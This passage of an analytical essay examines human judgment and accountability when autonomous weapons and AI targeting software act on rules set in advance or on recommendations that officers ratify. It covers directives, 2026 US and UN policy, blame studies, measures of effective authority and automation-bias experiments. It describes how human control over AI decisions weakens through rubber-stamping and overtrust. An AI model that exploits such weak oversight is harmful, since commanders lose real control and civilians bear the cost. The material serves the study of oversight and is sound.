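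The directive would list the authorised missions, the expected terrain and weather, the commander's goals and risk preferences, who is accountable for each function, and what the system must record. It would also cover inaction. Devitt asks, for example, whether an autonomous vessel should help people on a stranded ship if that would reveal its position.

Once deployed, the system would compare what it senses with the baseline in the directive and identify any differences. For the valley, the baseline would record an empty village, and a drone might detect lights or parked cars. But if the drone can't detect people indoors, the baseline is still only an assumption.

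In medicine, a directive's validity depends on what the patient knew and how thoroughly they discussed the options, as well as on their consent. Devitt applies the same standard to commanders, arguing that one who was given only partial information, chosen to suit somebody's agenda, would not be morally responsible for the result. The standard matters because a commander can also ratify someone else's decisions in advance. If a contractor or a program drafts a 60-page directive and the commander signs it without reading it, that one signature covers every strike made under it.

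Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Care directives have helped some patients, but she cites extensive evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and earlier conversations seldom covered what happens next. She suggests that machines may be easier to plan for, since people can restrict them to a few functions and they will not change their minds. At the school, however, the people who wrote the directive would have wanted the machine to change its mind. Care directives also guide a relative or doctor, who can see when the patient's situation differs from the one in the document. When no human is in contact with the machine, nobody can make that check for an advance control directive.

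### Proportionality and surrender

An attack is disproportionate, and so unlawful, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The expected harm and the anticipated advantage can both change within minutes. Yet Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Devitt stresses that commanders must decide for themselves what is proportionate in the circumstances, although courts have developed the standard of a "reasonable military commander".

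Judging a class of strikes by its average result can hide a strike that a commander would refuse. Suppose the people who wrote a targeting rule simulate 100 strikes that it would allow. Ninety kill no civilians, nine kill one each, and one kills 30. That is 39 deaths, or 0.39 per strike, which a commander might accept to stop the shelling of a town. The same commander would refuse the strike that kills 30, and the average doesn't excuse it, because the law applies to each attack.

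A rule could forbid attacks within 200 metres of any building. If that excludes 25 of the 100 strikes, including the worst one and six of the nine that kill one civilian, the other 75 would kill three people, or 0.04 per strike. The commander gives up a quarter of the launchers but no longer needs to know which buildings are occupied, and the school would have been safe. Judgment exercised in advance works best when it makes a hard assessment like this one unnecessary, rather than making it early.

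Surrender is harder to avoid, because it can happen wherever there are enemy soldiers. At 03:20 another crew climbs out of its launcher, far from any building, and the four soldiers raise their hands. The launcher is still a lawful target, but the law protects people who have clearly surrendered. The software counts four people, and the rule allows the attack. Engineers could add a detector for raised hands, but soldiers also surrender by waving a cloth or calling on the radio. An enemy who learned about the detector might also fake the gesture to protect launchers. A human watching a video feed could misread the scene too, but could wait a minute or ask someone.

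Responsibility can also be diluted when many people contribute to a rule. The intelligence officer correctly reported what the latest images showed. The engineer's sensors met their specification, the lawyer approved the rule on the understanding that the village was empty, and the tester ran it only on empty villages. The commander relied on all four. Each choice was defensible, but nobody was responsible for checking that the village was still empty. *Losing the Loop* recognises this danger in its table of autonomy levels, where human authority moves upstream and responsibility diffuses across the system's lifecycle once systems select and carry out actions within defined missions. Patriot's classification criteria, which a British Tornado happened to meet, are a real example of a choice made upstream, far from the crew that fired.

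### US policy in 2026

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, governs autonomy in US weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Since the directive permits such weapons, subject to review, the judgment it requires can't always be about each target. The two-hour rule might well meet this requirement, but it is hard to be sure because, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the quoted phrase has lacked a clear definition.

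In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets. The document is unpublished, but Bloomberg reviewed it for a story carried by The Straits Times, *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. According to the doctrine, current systems have a human in the loop who initiates actions. It envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

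A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The two statements are compatible if the official meant present practice and the doctrine describes the future. If that future arrives, the human will turn the system on or off instead of approving each action, and much more will depend on what people decided beforehand.

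President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It calls for AI systems to be controllable, so that people can monitor them and take corrective action. It also calls for robustness, which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". Robustness can be the wrong goal for a rule set in advance. The drone at the school performed well outside the conditions that the people who wrote its rule had in mind, and they would have wanted it to stop.

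It is uncertain whether the Pentagon has reissued the directive. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a memo of 30 November about a proposed headquarters for the military's drone efforts and does not mention a new version of the directive. This is weak evidence that no new version exists, because the article is about another subject and the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it.

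Congress may define the requirement more closely. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

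The two-hour rule would probably not comply with the Senate text, because nobody could intervene once the drones lost contact. But the reported provisions don't require an advance authorisation to expire or to have a single owner.

The text had not become law by the autumn. The House passed its own bill, which included a programme for reporting AI incidents, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, a week after the Senate failed to open debate on its version (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In October, The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still treated the content of the final bill as open. According to the memo Vincent obtained, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers to the new command if legislation is "not forthcoming", which suggests Congress had not settled at least that part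 by the end of November.

Even a clear rule for autonomous weapons might not cover the software in the invented targeting cell, because it waits for a signature. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the directive to any software agent that commands a weapon, and to any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. The second category could include software that only nominates targets, if nominating counts as an action.

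### NATO, the Red Cross and the UN talks

NATO's principles for AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, resemble the American wording and require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for much more. According to Devitt, in 2021 it called for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, and a ban on autonomous weapons that apply force to people. In November 2026 the Committee again called for a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)).

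The draft text in the UN weapons talks calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", as quoted in BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*. The table applies each position to the two-hour rule.

| Position | What it asks for | Could a rule written in advance be enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US directive | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Probably, since it doesn't require a judgment on each target |
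| NATO principles | Appropriate judgment and care, with clear responsibility | Probably, if it is clear who answers for the rule |
| Red Cross | Supervision and timely intervention, and no direct targeting of people | No, because the drones are out of contact |
| UN draft | Judgment and control that suit the context | It depends on who decides what the context requires |

Governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, rather than begin negotiating a treaty, at the review conference of the UN convention on conventional weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The group had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument, without settling its legal status. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press'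 *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and the convention works by consensus. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement that left a binding treaty possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

The vague wording probably helps governments agree, since those that want a human to approve each strike and those that prefer limits set in advance can both call their approach appropriate to the context. But it gives an investigator little help in judging a particular strike.

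### When an advance judgment counts

A judgment made in advance could reasonably count as a decision about a later strike if the facts that would have changed the minds of the people who made it could also have stopped the weapon. Five conditions make this more likely.

The first is that the rule states its limits, including its assumptions. Its authors should list every fact that would have led them to refuse, and say whether the drone checks it, a person checked it beforehand or nobody can check it. "The village is empty" would then have been listed as checked beforehand, with the date of the images. If a fact that nobody can check could make a strike unlawful, the authors should narrow the rule until that fact no longer matters, as the 200-metre limit does for occupied buildings.

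The tests also have to resemble the conditions of use. If the drones make no serious mistake in 300 simulated runs, their true failure rate could still be about 1 percent. That figure applies only to situations like the simulated ones, so 300 runs over empty villages don't show how the drones would perform over an occupied one. Testers who did not write the rule should choose some of the cases, because the people who wrote it are unlikely to test an assumption they haven't noticed.

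The system must also detect when conditions differ from those its planners expected, and then stop or ask a human. But if a drone checks 20 facts on each flight and each check has an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm, about a third of flights will end early because of false alarms. Planners will be tempted to make the checks less sensitive, and if they do, they should record that choice as carefully as the choice of targets.

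When a rule expires should depend on the age of the evidence as well as the length of the mission. The rule lasted two hours, but suppose the images of the village were five days old. If the chance that people return is 1 percent in any hour, the chance that they return is 2 percent over the two-hour mission but about 70 percent over the five days. A short window gives little protection when the information behind it is old. The record that listed the Minab school as a military site was years out of date. A flight over the village at 01:50 might have revealed cars outside the school.

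Finally, one named person must be responsible for the whole rule, including the assumptions that connect its parts, and have the power to suspend it. In the valley this would be the commander, who should be able to explain what the drones can't see. If another officer takes command at 03:00, that officer should review and sign the rule, or recall the drones if they can still be reached. If they can't, the first commander should have written the rule to end at the handover.

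## Who is blamed when a ratified recommendation goes wrong?

Naming one person as accountable for a rule or a strike gives an investigator somewhere to start, but it can also lead people to blame that person even if they controlled little. This risk is high after a ratification, because the log records who signed but not who set the score threshold or the pace.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can protect an automated system much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the whole system fails, the nearest operator takes the moral and legal blame, while the technology still looks sound. The proposed reprimand in the Patriot case may be an example.

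One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the Airbus A330's airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so the aircraft switched to a mode in which the pilots had primary control, and it lost the protection that normally stops a pilot from stalling it.

One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, but recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air should have been about 3 degrees, and the plane would stall at about 10. It reached 23 and later 41 degrees, so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action set off the alarm. Neither pilot could feel the other's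 inputs through the control stick. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

Several groups had shaped those minutes. Designers had chosen how the warnings and sticks worked. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, so had little practice flying by hand. The French investigators listed system feedback, training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news reports began with the pilots, and CNN mentioned the known sensor problem only in the second half of its story.

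The pilots made a fatal error, and Elish accepts that they should have had the time and knowledge to recover. But she objects that the rules left almost nobody else to blame. Under the certification standards she describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A US regulation makes the pilot in command the "final authority" on the aircraft's operation, and courts have consistently upheld that. By the same logic, targeting software works correctly if it shows an officer a label for 20 seconds and records the answer, regardless of what the officer could see.

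Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly just after a highly publicised accident. Her cases illustrate the pattern well, but she chose them for that purpose, so they cannot show how common it is.

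### When a human and a machine both err

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) studied how people divide blame by asking them to judge fictional crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Where a human and a machine shared control, one was the main driver and the other was a backup who could intervene. In some crashes the backup wrongly overrode a main driver who was on a safe course. In others the main driver made a mistake and the backup failed to correct it.

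Awad and colleagues found that when only one driver erred, participants gave that driver about the same blame whether it was a human (an average rating of 53) or a machine (50). When both erred, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points in the first study, which had 786 participants. The machine's rating included blame for its manufacturer, so the manufacturer was also blamed less than the human.

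In the second study, a fully autonomous car that failed to avoid the pedestrian got a rating of 76. When a human backup also failed to act, the machine's rating fell to 60, although it had made the same mistake. The gap between human and machine disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one person or five.

An officer who approves a wrong nomination resembles the backup who fails to correct the main driver, so these results suggest that the public would blame the officer more than the software. They also suggest that a company could reduce its own share of the blame by adding an approver, even one who prevents no errors.

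In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in four studies about bank loans. A two-member team made a harmful error, and nothing indicated which member had caused it. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They did so even when they imagined being that human. The effect seems to come from a belief that an AI has less freedom to choose. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, and findings about bank loans may not apply to war.

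### When people blame the machine or the general

Military studies are less consistent with the crumple zone. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. Participants blamed a drone operator less for civilian deaths as the machine became more autonomous. An approval button may weaken this effect, because it makes the operator look in control even if the software has done most of the work.

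In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) asked 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany to judge a case in which a general sends an aircraft to bomb a factory, but the pilot, either a human or an AI, bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Participants held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but still gave it an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, even though a machine cannot answer for what it does. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, and the combined responsibility of pilot and general was about the same in both cases.

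In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, participants without a meaningful choice felt less responsible for a crash but did not hold the developer more responsible. If officers react the same way, a headquarters that removes their meaningful choices could end up with nobody who feels answerable.

People may also blame a human for refusing to act. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which participants judged a drone strike that could stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child. They held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents similarly for either choice. An officer who expects this reaction has another reason to approve the machine's recommendation to strike.

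Other research finds that people judge machines more harshly. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a study by Franklin and colleagues in which automated drivers got more blame in every situation tested. *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* reports that people tend to blame an AI when it serves their interests. After the Minab school strike, some commentators speculated that a model made by Anthropic was partly to blame, but Lawfare argued that the real problem was the Pentagon's process for selecting targets. Blaming either the commander or the software can shield the other from blame.

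Who gets blamed seems to depend on who visibly acted, how much freedom people think the machine had, and who is judging. None of these experiments tested the case that matters most here, an officer who approves a machine's target in seconds because a superior set that pace.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Many disagreements about blame arise because people mean different things by responsibility. A person is causally responsible if their action helped bring about the outcome. Moral blame also depends on what the person knew and could have done. Legal liability is the punishment, discipline or payment the law attaches to the event. Command responsibility, in criminal law, makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

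Suppose a unit in the invented cell destroys a water tanker because the software labelled it a launcher. The approver had 20 seconds to decide, a limit that a commander had set unnecessarily, and the developer had concealed the software's uncertainty about such labels.

| Kind | Approver | Commander | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal contribution | The strike needed the signature | The pace ruled out a proper check | Officers trusted the label too much |
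| Moral blame | Little, unless the officer could safely have held the strike | Substantial, because the pace was avoidable | Substantial, because concealment was a choice |
| Legal liability | Perhaps discipline, but an honest mistake is rarely a war crime | Perhaps a breach of the duty to take precautions | Depends on the contract and on product law |
| Command responsibility | None, without subordinates | Only if a subordinate committed a crime | Normally none, without control over the forces |

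In the last row's case, if the approver honestly believed that the tanker was a launcher, there may be no crime by a subordinate for the commander to answer for. The commander who made the mistake could then likely escape command responsibility. Prosecutors could still examine the commander's own orders, and the state may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty.

The developer's liability can depend on whether it concealed a known danger. US law often protects military contractors from lawsuits over design defects. But under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), one condition of that protection is that the contractor warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government did not.

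Legal liability to pay for harm can also differ from moral blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

### Why approvers should still have to answer

Many officers would object that excusing approvers is dangerous. If "the machine told me" is a good defence, approvers have less reason to check what they approve. If the developer then blames the commander, and the commander blames the software, the victims' families may find nobody who will accept responsibility. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a case in which nobody can justly be blamed. Kneer and Christen trace the idea to the principle that people are responsible only for what they can sufficiently control.

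*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US Defense Department institute DKI APCSS, argues that decisions in war have always been hard to reconstruct, because people make them under stress and with poor information. Software can record the information it processed and the options it rejected. On this view, the record does not absolve a commander and may make it easier to hold the commander to account.

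Only limited evidence suggests that soldiers become careless when a machine does part of the work. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike might cause high collateral damage. In simulated shooting decisions reported by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI had no significant effect in simple situations where people trusted what they saw. Neither result shows what soldiers would do if they knew they could never be blamed.

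Approvers should have to explain what they did, as the objection says, but that does not make them guilty. An officer who had 20 seconds and no video should say so at an inquiry, and that testimony is evidence against whoever set the pace. Punishing the officer would not give the next one more time, and it might make matters worse, since officers who expect punishment have good reason to hide how little they checked. An officer who knew for months that the checks were impossible and never reported it bears some blame, provided there was a safe way to report it.

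Naming a responsible officer may not reassure the public either. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with 999 Americans, found no evidence that explicitly assigning responsibility to military leaders increased support for autonomous weapons.

### Accountability in proportion to authority

A fairer approach is to hold each person responsible for as much as they could have changed. The invented cell roughly illustrates this. As before, a full review takes 15 minutes and catches every error, and officers approve whatever they have no time to review. In the last two rows, the four officers would otherwise have spent all their time on full reviews.

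| Person | What the person could have done | Wrong strikes prevented per shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An approver who signs everything unread | Fully review 48 of 120 nominations | About 2 |
| The commander | Assign ten approvers instead of four | About 14 |
| The developer | Disclose that labels from overhead images are unreliable | About 10 |

The figures overlap, since ten approvers would catch all 24 errors even without the developer's warning. They are not shares of a fixed total, so blaming the commander does not reduce the developer's responsibility. They also measure influence rather than fault. A developer who tested honestly but missed the weakness could have much influence and little blame. The same could be true of a commander who had no more trained officers, although that commander could still have slowed the queue.

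The people who design the approval step deserve extra scrutiny because they decide what the approver can see and how long the approver has. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, similarly argues that accountability begins long before a commander authorises force. Under a reasonable rule, designers and commanders could cite an approver as a safeguard only if tests had shown that people in that position catch errors. Otherwise they would answer for wrong strikes as though the approval step did not exist. This would remove the advantage that manufacturers gained in the vehicle experiments when a human shared the error.

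### What blame can prove

Blame is poor evidence that the person blamed made the decision. Awad and colleagues found that people gave some blame even to the human inside a fully autonomous car, who had no part in driving it. An official inquiry should judge this better than the public, but its verdict may still be weak evidence. Suppose inquiries blame the approver in 80 percent of wrong strikes that the approver decided on and in 70 percent of those the approver only ratified. If the two kinds of strike are equally common, a finding of blame raises the chance that the approver decided from 50 percent to only 53 percent. The evidence behind the finding, such as which images the approver opened, is much more useful for telling whether the approver decided.

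Blame assigned early is even less reliable. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Within about a week, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in automatic braking.

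There may still be good reasons to hold someone legally liable who decided nothing. Under the rule about pilots in command, everyone knows beforehand who must answer, and victims do not have to work out what happened inside the computer. The rule also gives that person a reason to insist on better equipment and training, but this incentive works only if they have enough power to insist. A senior commander usually does and a junior approver with a fixed queue does not, so it makes more sense to hold the commander formally liable for the cell's strikes.

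An approver who could have checked and chose not to is in a different position from one who had no chance to check. Police said that the Uber driver had been streaming a television show before the crash, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may have taken blame that belonged partly to Uber, but she had also neglected her job. Similarly, the officer in the cell who has six minutes but never opens the imagery decides not to check it, without making any decision about the tanker.

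That officer signs 120 nominations in a shift, of which about six are wrong. The other 114 or so signatures are just as careless, but no one is likely to complain about them. A commander who investigates only strikes known to be wrong will therefore miss most of the carelessness, and may instead discipline a careful officer who made an honest mistake.

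## Can formal and effective authority be measured separately?

Holding people responsible for what they could have changed requires measuring their influence separately from their rank. In economics, Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, show how one person can hold formal authority while another has effective authority, which they call real authority. One of their examples is top executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

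### A boss and a subordinate

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss with formal authority and her subordinate look for a project among several that seem identical until someone investigates. With probability *E* the boss learns what every project is worth, and with probability *e* the subordinate does. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever he proposes. If only he is informed, he proposes his own favourite, and she accepts it because it is worth something to her on average. If neither is informed, they do nothing, because some projects would be so disastrous that picking one blindly would be worse.

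The subordinate therefore gets his way when he is informed and she is not:

subordinate's real authority = (1 - *E*) × *e*

Suppose *e* is 0.95. The subordinate's real authority is 0.095 when *E* is 0.9 and 0.855 when *E* is 0.1. The boss can overrule him in both cases.

Overload is one reason *E* falls. In the invented cell, the four officers have time to review 192 of 480 nominations fully, so *E* is about 0.4. If the software is treated as a subordinate with an *e* of 0.95, its real authority is 0.57. With twice as many nominations and the same officers, it would be 0.76. Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that when a project will become obsolete sooner, a boss investigates it less and is more likely to rubber-stamp it.

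*E* may also fall over months even if the workload stays the same. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI erodes the skills people need to oversee it, and that people who approve one prompt after another stop paying attention. This is a reason to repeat the measurement, but their position paper does not estimate how fast *E* declines.

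Real authority in someone else's hands does little harm if that person wants nearly the same thing. Aghion and Tirole call this congruence and represent it by *α*, the share of her best possible payoff that the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. If her best project is worth *B*, her expected payoff before the cost of investigating is

*E* × *B* + (1 - *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

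The table shows the result when *B* is 10 and *e* is 0.95.

| Congruence | Boss usually informed (*E* = 0.9) | Boss seldom informed (*E* = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High (*α* = 0.9) | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Low (*α* = 0.2) | 9.2 | 2.7 |

The subordinate gains the same amount of real authority in both rows, but the boss loses 1.2 in the first and 6.5 in the second. Congruence also affects *E*, because a boss who trusts her subordinate has less reason to investigate.

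### Why software is an unusual subordinate

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate works harder when the boss is less likely to overrule him, so the boss gets something in return for losing control. They conclude that the best-run firm in the model is always somewhat overloaded. But a targeting program doesn't search harder when the commander is too busy to overrule it, so overload lacks this benefit unless it encourages the analysts and engineers who work on the program to improve it.

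The model also assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing will admit it. Software may give a vehicle a label and a score even when the image is too poor to support either, so a commander can't assume every proposal is informed.

The boss in the model rubber-stamps the subordinate's favourite project because it is never worse for her than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that if a realistic project could lose her money, she could use her formal authority to demand evidence that ruled it out, provided she could verify it. Destroying a water tanker is worse than doing nothing, so an approver who hasn't investigated has good reason to demand such evidence before signing.

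The distinction between formal and effective authority still applies to software. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. For software, congruence is the match between what the commander wants and what the people who set the ranking rule wanted.

### Reading formal authority

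An investigator can establish formal authority from orders, written delegations and the software's permission settings. A trial refusal of a dummy nomination can show whether the settings match the orders.

Baum and Laux's 2026 causal taxonomy classifies these powers as gates, which require the person's consent, or switches, which let the person step in. It divides switches by when the person can act. Synchronous involvement means stepping in before the present output takes effect. Asynchronous involvement means reviewing outputs afterwards and changing how the system handles later ones. Anticipatory involvement means setting limits in advance and revising them based on experience. The table applies these terms to one shift in the invented cell and adds each person's actual influence.

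| Person | Formal position | Influence on this shift's 480 nominations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approver who signs everything unread | Gate | None, whatever the images show |
| Watch officer who can stop a strike after approval | Synchronous switch | Stops the 15 that look wrong |
| Auditor who reads the logs every Friday | Asynchronous switch | None, but may change next week's |
| Officer who sets the score threshold | Anticipatory switch | A stricter threshold would have removed 288 |

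A person's category depends on where the process begins and ends. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car needs the driver's consent to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for the driver to intervene. The driver is a gate for lane changes, a switch for route choice and neither during emergency braking. The approver in the cell is a gate for each strike but has no role in the filtering that reduced 6,000 objects to 480. An investigator should therefore record formal authority separately for each stage.

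### Estimating effective authority

Documents can't establish how much influence someone has. Aghion and Tirole suggest several ways to gauge it, including using questionnaires and looking at whom the decisions benefit and whom people in the organisation court. If analysts who want a vehicle struck lobby the officer who sets the threshold and ignore the approvers, the officer's choice is probably the one that matters.

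An experiment gives a more direct estimate, because an examiner can change one input and observe the outcome. In a hypothetical exercise, approvers choose between plan A and plan B in matched cases, and the examiner randomly varies which plan the machine recommends. They choose A 80 percent of the time when the machine recommends A and 30 percent of the time when it recommends B. The recommendation's influence is the difference, 50 percentage points.

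*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) treats recommendations like the treatments in a medical trial, which some patients take and others don't. If no approver ever chooses a plan because the machine recommended the other one, the figures imply that in 30 percent of cases the approvers would choose A whatever the machine recommended, in 20 percent they would choose B whatever it recommended, and in the remaining 50 percent they would follow the recommendation.

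Next, the examiner changes the facts while keeping the recommendation the same. The table shows how often approvers choose plan A.

| Evidence | Machine recommends A | Machine recommends B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favours A | 95% | 45% |
| Favours B | 65% | 15% |

Changing the evidence changes the choice by 30 percentage points, whichever plan the machine recommends. Finally, the examiner gives the same mix of cases to two officers. One chooses A 65 percent of the time and the other 45 percent, so changing the officer changes the choice by 20 points. These figures depend on how large a change the examiner makes, and they aren't shares of a total. Clearer evidence would probably have changed the choice by more than 30 points.

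An average influence of 50 points can hide large differences between officers. If half of them always followed the machine and the other half ignored it and chose A 60 percent of the time, the overall rates would still be 80 and 30 percent. The examiner therefore needs many cases from each officer. With 100 independent cases for each recommendation, the 50-point estimate is uncertain by about 12 points either way. That is precise enough to show that the machine influences the officers' choices, but not to rank the officers.

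A single number for the human's share is available from information theory. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines it as

human share = *H*(*Z* | automation) / *H*(*Z*)

where *Z* is the action taken and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows everything the automation contributed. An officer who always follows the machine scores 0. In the exercise, if the machine recommends each plan equally often and contributes nothing else, the approvers score about 0.81.

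But an officer who chose by tossing a coin would score 1, because nothing about the machine would help predict the choice. The measure shows how much of the outcome the machine leaves unexplained, which can be due to judgment, mood or luck. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, add measures for a single past event, including one of how reasonable the person's action was. The reasonableness measure should help distinguish the coin-tosser from an officer with good reasons.

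### Studies that vary the advice

People can follow a machine's advice even when it is random. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues simulated drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with an enemy or civilian symbol, and then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and participants could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

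In the first experiment, with 135 participants, people reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed and 1.2 percent of the time when it agreed. By the same calculation as in the exercise, the robot's influence was about 57 percentage points, compared with about 65 in the second experiment, which had 423 participants. The robot's disagreement reduced accuracy from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second.

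Participants did use some evidence of their own. They were more likely to reverse an answer that had been wrong, and those who stuck to their answer had been more confident in it from the start. Nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right, so they had little chance to discover that its advice was worthless. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The results are strong evidence that the robot influenced people, but weaker evidence that deferring to it was unreasonable given what they knew.

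Advice can also lead people to an option they would not otherwise have chosen. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Nobody chose person C without advice, but 35 percent did after learning that an AI had identified C, which made C the most common choice.

Training and skill may reduce a machine's influence. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point the aircraft-identification task from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public sample, all aged 25 or under with some university education. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst and was right or wrong at random. Participants were told either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that it was still being tested.

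Cadets changed their answers much less often than the public. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public in their summary statistics, but 6.5 and 11.6 percent in their comparison of conditions, so the ratio between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent) as when it was not (4.6 percent), while the public's rate hardly differed. It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

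Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Another likely reason is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 percent, which is close to guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The public survey also dates from 2022 and the cadets' from 2025, when AI was more familiar.

The experiment also included cases without advice, but participants couldn't revise their answers in those cases, so the cases can't show how often people would have changed their minds anyway.

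### A court that withheld the recommendation

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, and randomly chose when the judge saw a risk assessment. The assessment recommended either cash bail or release on a signature, without a deposit. The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case, so they could compare it with the judge's decisions in hearings where it was withheld.

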